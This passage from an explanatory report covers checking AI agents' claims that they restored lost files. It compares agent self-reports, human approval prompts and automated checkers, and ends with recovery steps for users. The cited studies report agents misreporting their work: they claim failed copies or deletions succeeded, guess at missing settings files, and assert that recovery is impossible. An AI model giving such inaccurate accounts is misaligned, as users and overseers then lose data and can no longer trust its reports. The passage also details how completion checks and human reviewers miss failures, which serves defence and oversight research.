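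### A program that inspects the state

A program that compares files with a baseline is not swayed by confident wording, and it gives the same answer each time for the same files. It should run outside the agent's session, with a test that the agent can't edit. Orzechowski and colleagues built a checker of this kind for their data service. It looked at the service every three seconds until the deadline. They compared it with four other ways of deciding whether a task was complete:

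| Basis for the decision | Failed copies accepted (of 23) | Successful copies not accepted (of 33) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| No error or health alarm | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 reading the transcript | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One look at the state when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Repeated looks until the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

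The last row has no errors by definition, because the researchers used this checker to decide which runs had succeeded. In the row above it, checking once worked well for copies but missed more than half of the failed deletions, so it's worth repeating a comparison later.

In further runs, the program had to confirm the result before the agent could report success. If the result was wrong or late, the program waited or had the agent try again. It eventually confirmed 109 of 112 copies and marked the other three as unverified. Later observations contradicted none of the 109. For two Claude models, the procedure raised the cost of running the agent by 5% to 17%.

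The main objection is that someone has to specify the correct state first. Orzechowski and colleagues tested only whether the copied file was the right size, so a file of that size with the wrong contents would have passed.

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens without a full specification, using a system that handles long office tasks on a computer. When the agent says it has finished, a separate model inspects the saved files. This checker receives the user's request but not the agent's account of its work. In one case, it found that a calendar contained only 8 of 14 events, even though the downloaded file was complete. However, it passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. It was good at finding missing or unsaved output, but it had no independent source for the correct values. In the invented example, such a checker might find that the settings files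 are missing if the request mentions them, but it couldn't tell that the four guessed files are wrong.

For exact restoration, a baseline provides the specification. For files without one, the objection holds in full.

The check can also fail without anyone noticing. *Coati* (2026), which describes an agent for mobile phones, reports that two of 116 completion checks timed out and the system recorded the tasks as done. The system now marks such tasks as unverified. In another run, the agent had to hide every listing marked as sold but hid only one of six. The check accepted this because the other five were below the bottom of the screen. The checker later received a record of each item the agent had handled. With the improved check, 5.4% of accepted completions were false, compared with 8.0% without any check. The difference is based on 16 and 9 cases, so it could be due to chance.

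### A person

A person can decide what the right state is, which no program can do alone, but people pay less attention when they have to check too much. Most of the evidence concerns approval prompts, which ask the user to allow an action before the agent takes it. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. In 80 of these 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to decide. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do to the files.

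*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2012 in which few users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for more approvals can make an agent less safe. In its example, a reviewer who gets five requests reads each one carefully, while a reviewer who gets hundreds is likely to approve a harmful action somewhere near the three-hundredth. One response is to let the agent act freely inside a restricted environment. Anthropic found that this cut the number of permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction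 Problem* (2026). Another is to let a language model approve actions, but *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) points out that users may have little or no control over that model.

These studies do not measure how often users check a finished report, the habit that matters for restoration claims. A user who has just lost files is probably more alert than one facing a routine prompt. Yang and colleagues followed 286 cases in which a user challenged an agent's report and the agent admitted a problem. Resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. Users who expect this much effort may still accept a plausible report, particularly late in a long session.

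Human review is most useful for the items a program has already flagged. In the invented example, those are the 20 files outside Git, especially the four guessed settings files.

### What to do when an agent reports a restoration

Users should expect a recovery to be incomplete. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, collected 128 public reports of people using the recovery features of agent products. Only 19 described a full recovery, while 54 described a partial one and 45 a failure. Like other public complaints, these reports probably overrepresent failures, but they give good reason to check. A user can do so in this order:

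1. Stop further writes. Stop the agent and its subagents, and pause syncing services, scheduled jobs and any other program that writes to the affected files. If some files have no known copy, stop using that disk, because new data can overwrite what is left of them.
2. Preserve what remains. Copy the folder in its current condition to another disk, along with the session transcript and any logs. Turn off the automatic deletion of old backups and snapshots. If deleted files may still be on the disk, copy the whole disk, including its free space, before trying any recovery tool.
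3. Find a baseline from before the damage that the agent could not have changed, such as a manifest, a commit ID or a backup on another machine. Check that it is the right version, because a program can restore a rejected one exactly, as Zhang and Liu found. If part of the data has no baseline, record its condition as unknown.
4. Compare the restored data with the baseline, using a program that the agent does not control. Make sure the comparison ran to the end, and list the missing, changed and extra items. Then look for colleagues' later work, because Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring the original bytes can erase it. Repeat the comparison after the syncing services and other programs have restarted.
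5. Check effects outside the files. Look through payment, email and cloud accounts for anything the agent did, and for records that no longer agree with the restored data. Start the application and try its main functions, with messages and payments blocked until the data is right.
6. Test any claim that recovery is impossible. Ask the agent where it looked, then try the places it could not reach, such as a syncing service's deleted files, other devices and the hosting company's own backups. Contact the company quickly, since its copies may expire.

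Deleted data can remain on a disk even when recovery tools fail to retrieve it. In an experiment in *Static Detection of Post-Quantum Cryptographic Algorithms in Stripped Binaries* (2026), two standard forensic tools could not recover a deleted program from a disk image, but a search of the raw image found part of its contents in the free space. The researchers were looking for a known table of numbers and did not rebuild the program, so the experiment does not show that the whole file could be recovered. If the lost file is valuable, the user can still take the disk copy from step 2 to a data recovery specialist.
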